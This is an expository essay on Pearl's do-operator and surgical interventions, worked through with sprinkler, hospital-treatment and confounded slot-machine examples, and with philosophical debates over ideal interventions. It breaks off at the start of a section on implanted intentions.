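# Pearl's do-operator and the limits of surgical interventions for reasoning about agency

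## Causal models, decisions and policies

A causal model describes mathematically which parts of a system affect which others, and how. The field grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since contributed to it. One of its central tools is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, a notation for setting a variable to a value from outside the system. Its meaning is fairly clear for sprinklers and drug doses, but less clear when the variable is a person's choice, because people respond to what they know, and they may know about the intervention.

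*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as its running example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and can choose to go to university. A firm wants to hire hard workers, but the only information its automated hiring system has about applicants is whether they have a degree. If somebody forces the worker to get a degree, whether the worker is better off depends on whether the firm knows about this when it decides how to hire. To work out the answer in each case, we need a way to write down who affects whom, and then what each party does with the information it has.

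### Variables, graphs and mechanisms

A variable is any feature of the system that can take one of several values, such as whether a window breaks, how much schooling a person has, or how high a gas flame burns. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. The graphs here have no loops, so no variable indirectly causes itself.

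Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, the knob affects the gas level, and the gas level and the igniter together affect the flame, so the knob is an indirect cause of the flame. If the modeller leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause, even though the grill has not changed.

Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its parents' values. The grill's mechanisms are arithmetic. The flame (from 0 for off to 3 for high) equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. If chance is involved, the mechanism can be a table of conditional probabilities instead.

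*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, has a well-known example about a garden sprinkler. Three of its variables are enough here: the season, whether it rains, and whether the sprinkler is on. The season has an arrow to each of the other two, and there is no arrow between rain and sprinkler. Suppose there are just two seasons, equally likely, with these (invented) mechanisms:

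| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the sprinkler is on | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The graph lets us build the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying one factor per variable. This is the factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

For the garden, the factorisation is P(season, rain, sprinkler) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season). A dry season without rain and with the sprinkler on has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Because there is no arrow between rain and sprinkler, the sprinkler's factor leaves out rain. Once the season is known, learning whether it rained doesn't change the probability that the sprinkler is on. The factorisation also takes only five independent numbers, while a full table for three two-valued variables takes seven. With dozens of variables, the saving can determine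 whether anyone can write the model down.

The product alone does not make a graph causal. Reversing the first arrow, so that the sprinkler "causes" the season and the season causes the rain, gives different factors but the same joint probabilities: 0.5 for the sprinkler being on, times 0.8 for a dry season given that it is on, times 0.9 for no rain in a dry season, is again 0.36. Observing the garden therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs. Distinguishing them requires a further assumption, which *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* states explicitly, that each parent–child relationship is a separate, stable mechanism that could conceivably be changed without changing the others. For example, someone could disconnect the sprinkler from the season without expecting the seasons to change.

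A structural causal model goes further and makes every mechanism deterministic. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses Pearl's definition, in which each ordinary variable is a function of its parents and a random background variable that stands for whatever the model leaves out. To reproduce the sprinkler table, let the background variable U be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sprinkler is on in the dry season if U is below 0.8, and in the wet season if U is below 0.2.

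A second function gives the same probabilities. It keeps the rule for the dry season, but in the wet season the sprinkler is on if U is *above* 0.8. The two functions differ on whether a sprinkler that is on during a wet-season day would have been on had the season been dry. The answer is yes under the first function, since a U below 0.2 is also below 0.8, but no under the second. A structural model therefore contains more than a table of probabilities does, and a modeller who has only the table must get the rest from somewhere else.

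### Three kinds of question

Conditioning means updating on the news that a variable has a certain value. The probability of y given x is P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x), and Pearl reads the bar as "given that I know". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hidden dice, the background variables of a model whose ordinary variables are the sum and difference of the dice. The difference is zero with probability 1/6, but it is certain to be zero for someone who learns that the sum is 2, because both dice must then show 1. The sum is evidence about the difference because both depend on the same dice, even though the sum does not cause the difference.

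Inference can also go against the direction of the arrows. In the garden, the overall probability of rain is 0.35. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on should raise the probability of a dry season from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the probability of rain to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The sprinkler is evidence about the weather but does not influence it.

This is why Pearl separates learning a value from setting it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

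- **Seeing**, written P(y | x), asks what an observation of X implies about Y, as when a doctor reads a symptom.
- **Doing**, written P(y | do(x)), asks what would happen to Y if someone set X to x, as when a person with a headache considers an aspirin.
- **Imagining otherwise**, written P(y_x | x′, y′), asks what Y would have been under a different X, given what in fact happened, as with the salary Joe would have if he had finished college instead of leaving after two years.

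The scheme is still standard; *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the same three levels. If questions at one level can be answered with a model, so can questions at the levels below, but generally not those at the levels above. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, complete data from one level do not determine the answers at the next level up.

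One of Pearl's examples of an intervention is a shop doubling its price. He points out that past sales figures cannot establish what will happen, because customers will react to the new price, and their choices may differ considerably from those they made when the price rose before. Pearl says little in this example about what the customers know or why they react as they do. A model that includes these factors has to represent the customers as making decisions.

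### Decisions and decision rules

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 in the sprinkler's row describe the gardener's habits. To work out what the gardener will do instead of writing it down in advance, the usual tool is the influence diagram, which *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a 1995 paper by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, credits to Howard and Matheson (1981). It is a graph with chance nodes for ordinary variables, decision nodes for what an agent chooses, and utility nodes for what the agent cares about. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable it comes from when deciding. Influence diagrams need not be causal, so Everitt and colleagues require the arrows to follow the causal structure of the environment, and call the result a causal influence diagram.

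In the gardener's diagram, season and rain are chance nodes and the sprinkler is a decision node. The sprinkler has an incoming arrow from season but not from rain, because the gardener sets it the evening before, without knowing whether it will rain. Both rain and sprinkler have arrows to a utility node. Suppose a watered lawn adds 10 to the gardener's utility, whether the water comes from rain, the sprinkler or both, and running the sprinkler reduces it by 5.

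Unlike the other nodes, the decision node has no mechanism yet. The diagram specifies what the gardener can see and wants, but not what the gardener does. The gardener supplies this mechanism by choosing a decision rule, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each possible observation. With two seasons and two actions, there are four deterministic rules. The gardener compares rules by their expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

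| Decision rule | Expected utility in the dry season | Expected utility in the wet season | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| On if dry, off if wet | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Off if dry, on if wet | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Always off | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

With the sprinkler off, the gardener's expected payoff is 10 times the probability of rain, and with it on, the payoff is 10 − 5 = 5 whatever the weather. The second rule has the highest expected payoff. The gardener's old habit of turning the sprinkler on with probability 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the wet season is also a decision rule, and its expected payoff is 5.0.

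Until the gardener picks a rule, the probability that the sprinkler is on is undefined, and so are the probabilities of anything downstream of it. The choice of rule doesn't affect the other variables, so the probability of rain is 0.35 under all four rules. Once the gardener has picked, the rule becomes one of the model's mechanisms and the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Everitt and colleagues note that the standard definitions of intervention then apply.

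A decision is the value of one variable on one occasion, such as "the sprinkler is on today". A decision rule, such as "on if dry, off if wet", also covers conditions that may never occur. An outsider could interfere with either. Switching the sprinkler on by hand for a day leaves the gardener's rule unchanged, and persuading the gardener to adopt a new rule may not change whether the sprinkler is on today. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. The gardener makes only one decision, so the gardener's policy is a single decision rule.

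### More than one agent

Influence diagrams can represent several agents by giving each its own decision and utility nodes. In the job market example, the worker's temperament is a chance node with an arrow to the worker's decision about university, since workers know whether they are lazy. That decision has an arrow to the firm's hiring decision, but temperament does not, because the firm cannot observe it. Temperament does have an arrow to the firm's utility, so the firm cares about it and has to judge it by the degree.

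How good a policy is for one agent now depends on the policies of the others. A smaller game is enough to see how. Let the gardener share the lawn with a neighbour in a week when no rain will fall. A watered lawn is worth 10 to each of them, watering costs 5 to whoever does it, and a second watering adds nothing. Neither sees what the other does before choosing. The gardener's utility comes first in each cell:

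| | Neighbour waters | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Gardener waters** | 5, 5 | 5, 10 |
| **Gardener does not** | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

Since neither agent observes anything, a policy is a probability of watering. If the neighbour waters with probability q, the gardener's expected utility is 5 from watering and 10q from not watering. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' policies. The gardener's best response is to water if q is below one half and not to water if q is above one half. At exactly one half, every policy is a best response.

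The gardener's mechanism and the neighbour's mechanism thus depend on each other. The three-variable garden had no such dependence. The chance of rain in a dry season stays at 0.1 whatever the gardener's habits, but a neighbour who hears that the gardener now waters every day has a reason to stop.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. This game has three. In the first only the gardener waters, in the second only the neighbour waters, and in the third each waters with probability one half, which leaves the lawn dry a quarter of the time. It is not an equilibrium for both to water or for neither to, because either agent would then do better by switching.

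The definition gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another, so the question "how likely is the gardener to water?" has three answers: 1, 0 and one half. Hammond and colleagues accept this and treat the answer to a question about a game as a set of values, one for each equilibrium that fits what the questioner has observed or changed. They also allow for agents who do not play best responses, such as those who settle for a good-enough policy, so the set of answers also depends on how the agents are assumed to choose.

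## What the do-operator does and what it assumes

In a model where every variable, including any decision, has a mechanism, do(X = x) replaces the equation that determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the causal graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. Pearl (2013) calls this do-intervention atomic in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, and other writers call it hard or surgical.

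If the mechanisms are tables of probabilities, the same change removes one factor from the factorisation. What remains is the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), taken over every variable except X

This holds for states in which X equals x, and dividing their original joint probability by P(x | parents of X) gives the same answer. All other states get probability zero.

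If someone switches the garden sprinkler on by hand, the sprinkler's factor drops out and the factors for season and rain stay, so the probability of rain is still 0.35. In Pearl's own example, a barometer's falling needle is evidence of a coming storm, but if somebody pushes the needle down, its position is no longer evidence of one.

The formula implies that a do-intervention on X can change only variables downstream of X. It also implies that someone who knows the values of X and all its parents learns nothing more about the rest of the system from finding out whether somebody set X or it took its value in the usual way.

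Pearl gives a second way to write the operation. He adds a node F that has an arrow into X and no arrows coming in from the rest of the model. F is either "idle", in which case X follows its usual mechanism, or "do(x)", in which case X equals x. Ordinary conditioning on F = do(x) in this larger graph gives the same probabilities as surgery on the original graph.

### From Haavelmo to Pearl

Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea behind the do-operator to a 1943 paper in which the economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what would happen if a government held national income constant. Haavelmo kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the one for income, adding a term for government spending that adjusts to keep income constant. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this by "wiping out" the equation for the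 variable being fixed.

In 1993 Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines expressed the step in graphs as the removal of arrows, as did Pearl. The truncated factorisation is a special case of a theorem by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines about interventions that alter several conditional probabilities at once. They report that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991. Pearl added the do-calculus, three rules for exchanging, adding and deleting actions and observations in a formula. These rules let an analyst who knows the graph but only some of the probabilities work out the effects of some actions.

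Some economists think the translation into graphs left out a central part of Haavelmo's work, simultaneous causality, where two variables each influence the other. Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, point out that graphs without loops generally cannot represent it. Surgery can still work on models with loops. Given the equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, do(x) deletes the second and leaves the first, with x now a constant. However, a model with loops generally has no product of the form that the truncated factorisation requires.

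### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild cases of a disease, and its doctors mostly treat the severe ones. The figures are invented:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of treatment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of recovery if treated | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of recovery if untreated | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Severity has arrows to treatment and to recovery, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The treatment raises a severe patient's chance of recovery by 0.2 and lowers a mild patient's by 0.1.

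An analyst who compares treated with untreated patients is conditioning on treatment. Half of all patients receive treatment, and 80% of them are severe cases, so the treated group's recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Only 20% of untreated patients are severe cases, and that group's recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, which makes the treatment look harmful.

To find the effect of treating everyone, start from the factorisation P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(recovery | severity, treatment) and drop the middle factor, which describes the doctors' habits. Then sum over severity:

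- P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55
- P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

Both calculations use the same four recovery probabilities but weight them differently. Conditioning compares a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one, while the do-operator gives both groups the same mix of severity as the whole population. Without treatment, the patients doctors choose to treat would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, which is 0.24 below the rate for the patients they leave untreated. Treatment raises their recovery rate by 0.14, which leaves the gap of 0.10 seen in the records.

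The hospital can get 0.55 and 0.50 from its existing records if they include severity. Treated severe patients make up 0.40 of all patients and treated mild patients 0.10. Dividing each share by its probability of treatment, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.50 and 0.50, the mix in the whole population. If the records leave out severity, the hospital can't make this correction, but it could run a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss. The coin replaces the doctors' rule, so severity no longer affects who gets treatment, and comparing the two groups directly gives the right answer.

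The hospital's present practice achieves 0.57 overall, better than either 0.55 or 0.50, because the doctors mostly treat the patients who benefit. The basic do-operator sets X to the same value for every patient, so a rule such as "treat only severe cases" requires a different kind of intervention.

### What has to hold

The figure of 0.55 is a prediction for a hospital that treats everybody, based on the records of one that treats half, so it relies on the recovery mechanism being the same in both. A graph already needs its mechanisms to be separate in order to count as causal, and this property is called modularity or autonomy. Suppose instead that treating everyone leaves nurses with so little time for each patient that treated patients recover with probability 0.45 if severe and 0.50 if mild. The true recovery rate is then 0.475, which is worse than treating nobody. The economist Robert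 Lucas made a similar criticism in 1976 of the large economic models of the preceding decades, whose equations changed when governments changed their policies.

A do-intervention also takes full control of X. Suppose the hospital orders treatment for everyone, and all the severe patients accept but half of the mild ones refuse. Recovery is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.575. This is higher than the 0.55 from treating everyone, because the patients who refuse are among those the treatment would have harmed. The result of partial control therefore need not lie between the original recovery rate and the rate under full control. Since severity still influences who gets treatment, the order is a soft intervention, which gives X a new mechanism that may still depend on other variables.

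Even an experimenter with full control of X may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the placebo effect as its example. A drug does nothing, but patients recover more often because someone has given them a pill. An analyst who mistakes this for a clean intervention will credit the drug with the higher recovery rate. The do-operator excludes such routes, so the intervention can affect the outcome only through X.

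An intervention must also come from outside the model and be independent of X's usual causes. Suppose an experimenter looks at the atmospheric pressure and then freely decides to set the barometer needle to match. The needle will still predict storms as well as it did before. Likewise, if the organisers of a trial freely choose to give the treatment to 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients, they will get 0.52 and 0.62 again. Whether an action is an intervention in this sense therefore doesn't depend on whether it was freely chosen. A coin toss can be an intervention, and so can a natural event with the right causal history.

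An intervention needs a source outside the model. Pearl has written that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left to do the manipulating. Philosophers disagree about this. Alexander Reutlinger, for instance, objects that we can imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of nature to calculate what would happen next.

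Finally, "setting X" has to have a definite meaning. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a 2024 guide for researchers, gives weight loss as an example of a vague treatment because people can lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer or amputation. Setting someone's weight to 70 kilograms could mean any of these, and they will not have the same effect on health.

The philosopher James Woodward has a well-known definition of an intervention that overlaps with these assumptions. He defines an intervention I on X with respect to a particular outcome Y, and gives four conditions:

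| Woodward's condition | Nearest assumption behind do(X = x) |
|---|---|
| M1: I is the only cause of X | Full control of X |
| M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X | No side routes to the outcome |
| M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X | An outside source, independent of X's causes |
| M4: I leaves all causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y | No side routes, and in part modularity |

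Pearl's definition requires every mechanism except X's to stay intact, including any that leads from X to Y, whereas Woodward's conditions do not mention the link between X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement makes Pearl's version circular for anyone who wants to use interventions to define what it means for X to cause Y. The circularity is harmless for someone who, like the hospital, already has a causal model and wants to calculate with it.

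The two definitions also differ on whether the intervention has to be possible. Woodward's I is a process with its own causes and effects, so it makes sense to ask whether such a process could exist. Pearl's operator rewrites an equation and needs no process. Any physical means of moving the moon, such as bringing up another massive body, would probably disturb the tides directly and so violate Woodward's condition M2. Woodward still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull were different. But he rejects causal claims about a variable if the idea of changing it makes no sense. We have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, so on this view an animal's species doesn't cause it to be warm-blooded. Pearl's operator can still set the species in an equation linking the two, which some philosophers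 consider an advantage and others a defect.

### Policies that change many things at once

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks real policies rarely meet these conditions. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she objects that the do-operator represents an ideal intervention, while policymakers want to know what will happen when they carry out an actual policy. Such a policy "may affect a host of changes in other variables in the system", some of which the planners will not have foreseen.

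In *Is Scientific Knowledge Useful for Policy Analysis?* (2014), Pearl repeats two answers he had given her earlier. One is that the formalism handles compound interventions as long as the model describes them. In the hospital example, this means adding a node for nursing time, with an arrow to recovery. Treating everyone then sets both treatment and nursing time, so the truncated factorisation drops two factors instead of one. With 0.45 and 0.50 entered as the recovery rates for treated patients under stretched nursing, the formula gives the correct 0.475. Pearl gives Lucas the same answer in the Haavelmo paper. If an action I is meant to change X but has side effects, the analyst should compute P(y | do(I)) rather than P(y | do(x)).

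This is a good answer to the objection that the do-operator cannot represent messy policies. It is less helpful to the hospital, which has never treated everyone and so has no records from which to estimate 0.45 and 0.50. The hospital may not even have thought of nursing time. Cartwright's complaint covers side effects that nobody anticipated, which are by definition missing from the model.

Pearl's other answer is that scientists often want to know the ideal effect for its own sake. A government can restrict cigarette advertising, but no law or campaign available today can simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer because it is a fairly stable biological fact, while the effect of advertising varies between cultures. Pearl had also argued that knowing the biological effect would help in judging a wide range of policies.

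His 2014 paper limits that hope. Let Z be a policy, such as a cigarette tax, that is supposed to affect cancer through smoking. Pearl proves that if observational data alone do not determine the effect of Z, then knowing the effect of smoking on cancer does not, in general, determine it either. The hospital's order, which half of the mild patients refused, shows why. Suppose nobody recorded severity, but a trial has established the 0.55 with treatment and the 0.50 without, and the hospital knows that 75% of patients accepted treatment. The obvious estimate is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.5375. The true figure is 0.575, because the untreated quarter were all mild cases.

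The ideal effect of do(x) does help predict a policy's effect in some cases, such as when all the relationships are linear. If X has no effect on Y, a policy that works only through X has no effect on Y either. For example, if smoking did not cause cancer, taxing cigarettes would not prevent it. And if a policy enforces X without exception and has no side effects, as when a government vaccinates everyone, its effect is the effect of do(x).

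### Variables nobody can set

Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether it makes sense to apply the do-operator to a state such as obesity, which no doctor can switch on or off directly. The statistician's slogan "no causation without manipulation" suggests that it does not. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a more specific case against studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes. Such studies compare people with different values of the body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, without specifying how anyone's BMI would be changed. Different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI may lead to different risks of death. Hernán and Taubman therefore called the outcome under "assigned to a BMI of 20" too vague a concept. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) quote and dispute this claim in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*.

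The condition at stake, called consistency, is that the outcome we observe in a person with X = x is the outcome that person would have had if someone had assigned X = x. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, presents it as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. People with X = x need not all have reached it in exactly the same way. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) states the usual requirement that differences between versions of an exposure should not matter much for the outcome. With BMI they plainly may matter, since a person can reach a BMI of 20 through exercise or cancer.

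Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of producing it. Suppose exercise has one arrow to obesity and another to death. Then do(obesity = x) cuts the first arrow and keeps the second, so obesity changes while people exercise as much as before. The effect of obesity on death does not depend on whether one might have used diet or exercise to change obesity, because the surgery uses neither. Pearl compares this to tyre pressure. Changing the pressure of a gas requires changing its volume, temperature or amount, and each of these can have side effects, yet engineers still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. Anyone who wants the effect of reducing obesity by a particular means can define a separate quantity for it.

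That leaves the question of what use the effect of an impossible action could be. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, treats do(x) as an ideal intervention and gives three uses for it:

- It limits what future interventions can achieve through X. If setting cholesterol to a low level would barely lengthen life, there is little point in looking for better ways to lower cholesterol. A diet that does more for life expectancy than this limit allows must owe much of its benefit to something else.
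- It helps to predict the effects of actions people can take. If a diet I affects life expectancy Y only through cholesterol X, and no hidden factor influences both X and Y, then E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) × E[Y | do(x)].
- It can serve as an intermediate step in a proof. One well-known derivation of the effect of smoking on cancer passes through do(tar), the setting of tar deposits in the lungs, and the term has vanished by the last line. Pearl likens this to using complex numbers to prove a result about real ones.

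The second use depends heavily on the condition about hidden factors. It uses the same weighted average that gave 0.5375 instead of the correct 0.575 for the hospital's order. That result was wrong because severity influenced both treatment and recovery. Obesity very likely shares causes with early death, so the formula will often fail here too unless the analyst can measure those causes and adjust for them.

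Pearl also argues that claims about do(x) can be tested, though only indirectly. In one of his examples, researchers can manipulate I but not X, and I affects Y only through X. The model implies a formula for estimating the effect of I on Y from observational data alone. Researchers can then randomise I and compare the measured effect with that estimate. A mismatch would refute the assumptions behind the estimate of do(x), while a match would support them without settling what setting X would amount to in practice, which was the original complaint.

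Hernán has maintained his position. In 2016 he questioned whether structural models are always scientifically meaningful, given that different interventions often produce different estimates. On his Harvard web page, which lists papers from 2019, he still cites the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that people take for granted but is not a good scientific one.

Other defenders of his general approach say that the issue was never whether humans can perform the intervention. In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) want hypothetical interventions to be as unambiguous as possible, but require them to be feasible only when the study is meant to guide an immediate practical decision. On this view, much of Pearl's 2019 defence is beside the point, because it shows something these critics could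 accept, that an effect can be useful even if nobody can bring about its cause.

Their own position has a gap, however. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and others, say that it leaves entirely unclear what makes an intervention well defined. "Exercise for half an hour a day" is more specific than "lose weight", but it still covers swimming and running, and one could keep subdividing for ever. They also warn that if states cannot be causes, epidemiologists must stop counting high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes as causes, along with obesity.

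The most important point in the exchange seems to be Pearl's concession that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should be represented by many bodily factors. Two people with the same BMI can differ greatly in fat and muscle, so there is probably no single stable mechanism leading from BMI to death, and do(BMI = 20) is about as vague as Hernán and Taubman said. If X is instead the amount of fat in a particular tissue, their objection is much weaker, even though no surgeon could change only that amount. The choice of variable therefore seems to matter more here than whether anyone can manipulate it.

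Age is a harder case, because finer measurement does not help. A person's age is today's date minus the date of birth. In a graph that contains both dates, do(age = 30) applied to a sixty-year-old produces someone who was born sixty years ago and is thirty. If the modeller omits the dates, the calculation works, but only because the graph no longer shows the contradiction. An employer's treatment of older applicants is easier to study by changing the age on the application form, which alters what the employer learns but not the applicant's age.

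## Setting an agent's action or state of mind from outside

A gardener's sprinkler is much easier to set than a person's age, since anybody can switch it on. The truncated factorisation for do(sprinkler = on) gives the right probabilities of rain and of a watered lawn, but it leaves out the gardener's decision rule. Suppose one gardener waters only in the dry season and another waters every day. Once an outsider has set the sprinkler, the models of the two gardens are identical, because they differed only in the factor that the operator removes. We therefore cannot work out from do(on) or do(off) which gardener we are dealing with, why the sprinkler was on yesterday, or whether the gardener would still turn it on if the season changed.

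This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the effects of watering, but it can matter to someone who has to decide when to water. The gardener's best rule was to follow the season, and neither do(on) nor do(off) can express that rule.

In *Causality*, Pearl draws a related distinction between acts and actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, as a product of the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings. His example is that Adam ate the apple because Eve handed it to him. An action is an option the agent is still weighing, as when Adam wonders what God will do if he eats it. Observers can predict an act and treat it as evidence of the agent's motives, but an action offers no such evidence until the agent carries it out and it becomes an act. The do-operator is meant for actions, and ordinary conditioning deals with acts.

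### Gamblers who should change their minds

People often feel drawn to an option before they choose it. They can then treat the pull as an act, which is evidence about their situation, and the choice itself as an action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), invented a casino where doing this triples a gambler's chance of winning. ("Bandit" is the usual name for the problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, after the slot machine.)

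The casino has two slot machines. Which one attracts a gambler depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, but the gamblers are unaware of this. The casino's managers have worked it out. They install machines that can sense drunkenness, and set the odds so that gamblers are always drawn to the worse machine. The four situations are equally likely:

| Situation | Gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
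|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of 0.10 and 0.20. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors test them by recruiting gamblers from the floor and assigning them to machines at random. Under random assignment, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the average of all four figures in its column, and the casino passes the inspection.

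Both rates are correct, but they give a gambler no reason to prefer either machine. A gambler drawn to machine 1 must be in the first or the last situation, where machine 2 pays 0.50 or 0.40. The reverse holds for a gambler drawn to machine 2. Gamblers therefore do best by noticing which machine they are about to play and then playing the other one. This wins 45% of the time, the best possible rate even with full knowledge of the drunkenness and the lights.

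This doesn't show up in the inspectors' trial because the trial mixes two groups. Half of the people assigned to machine 2 were going to play it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If q is the chance of winning for the other half, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. An analyst with both the trial results and the records of ordinary play can therefore find the best rule before anyone has tried it. With three or more machines, there are too many unknowns for this calculation. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest interrupting gamblers as they reach for a machine, recording which one, and then assigning them a machine at random.

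In symbols, the usual advice is to choose the machine a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The new advice is to choose the a with the highest E[Yₐ | X = x], where x is the machine the gambler is about to play. The second expression belongs to the third of Pearl's levels, imagining otherwise, because it combines the machine the gambler was about to play with the result of playing a different one.

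Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated 1,000 plays, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. A standard learning method that ignored inclinations won about 150 fewer plays than a player who knew everything, matching the expected loss of 0.15 per play. The shortfall dropped to about 11 wins when the method used the inclination as an observation, and to about 1 when a modified version also started from the records of ordinary play.

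In another version of the casino, observational and experimental data favor different machines. Gamblers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but under random assignment they win 35% on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. The best rule is again for gamblers to go against their inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

### Keeping the inclination in the graph

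Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, represent the gambler's rule by giving the intended action its own node, with an arrow to the action the gambler finally takes. The intention keeps its usual causes, and only the final action gets a new mechanism. In this larger graph, "play the other machine" is an ordinary decision rule. They prove that the best rule that can use the intention is never worse than the best rule that can't, since using it is optional. The two are equally good if no hidden factor influences both the intention and the outcome.

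*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) describes a car whose computer senses which way the driver turns the wheel and makes the final decision about where the car goes. The driver's movement may reflect road conditions that the computer cannot detect, so the computer may steer worse if it ignores that movement. Two decisions in a row are harder to handle, because overriding the driver's turn signal may change what the driver then wants to do with the wheel. The computer can still observe this new inclination, but not the one the driver would have had without the override.

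How often this matters in practice depends on who is choosing. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that it should rarely matter when the chooser is a computer program. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program probably knows what causes its choices. The gambler's case depends on lacking such access to oneself. The argument seems right for a program that learns from its own behaviour, but it doesn't apply to one that learns from the records of human doctors, whose reasons may not be in the data.

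*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that overruling the decisions of doctors and patients is often impossible or unethical, so nobody can collect data on what happens when they act against their inclination. It proposes using data on whether patients took their assigned treatment, which partly reveals the same hidden factors.

People also change their minds while deliberating, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the last intention before the action. But gamblers who have learned to switch may begin to reach for the other machine straight away. If they then switch again, they are back to winning 15% of the time. Switching works only while the intention arises in the same way as it did before they learned to switch.

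### Implanted intentions

The inspectors controlled the gamblers' actions but not their states of mind. Psychologists and philosophers often ask about an earlier step, such as whether an intention caused an action. On the interventionist account of causation, which Woodward has done most to develop, this means asking what would happen if someone intervened on the intention.

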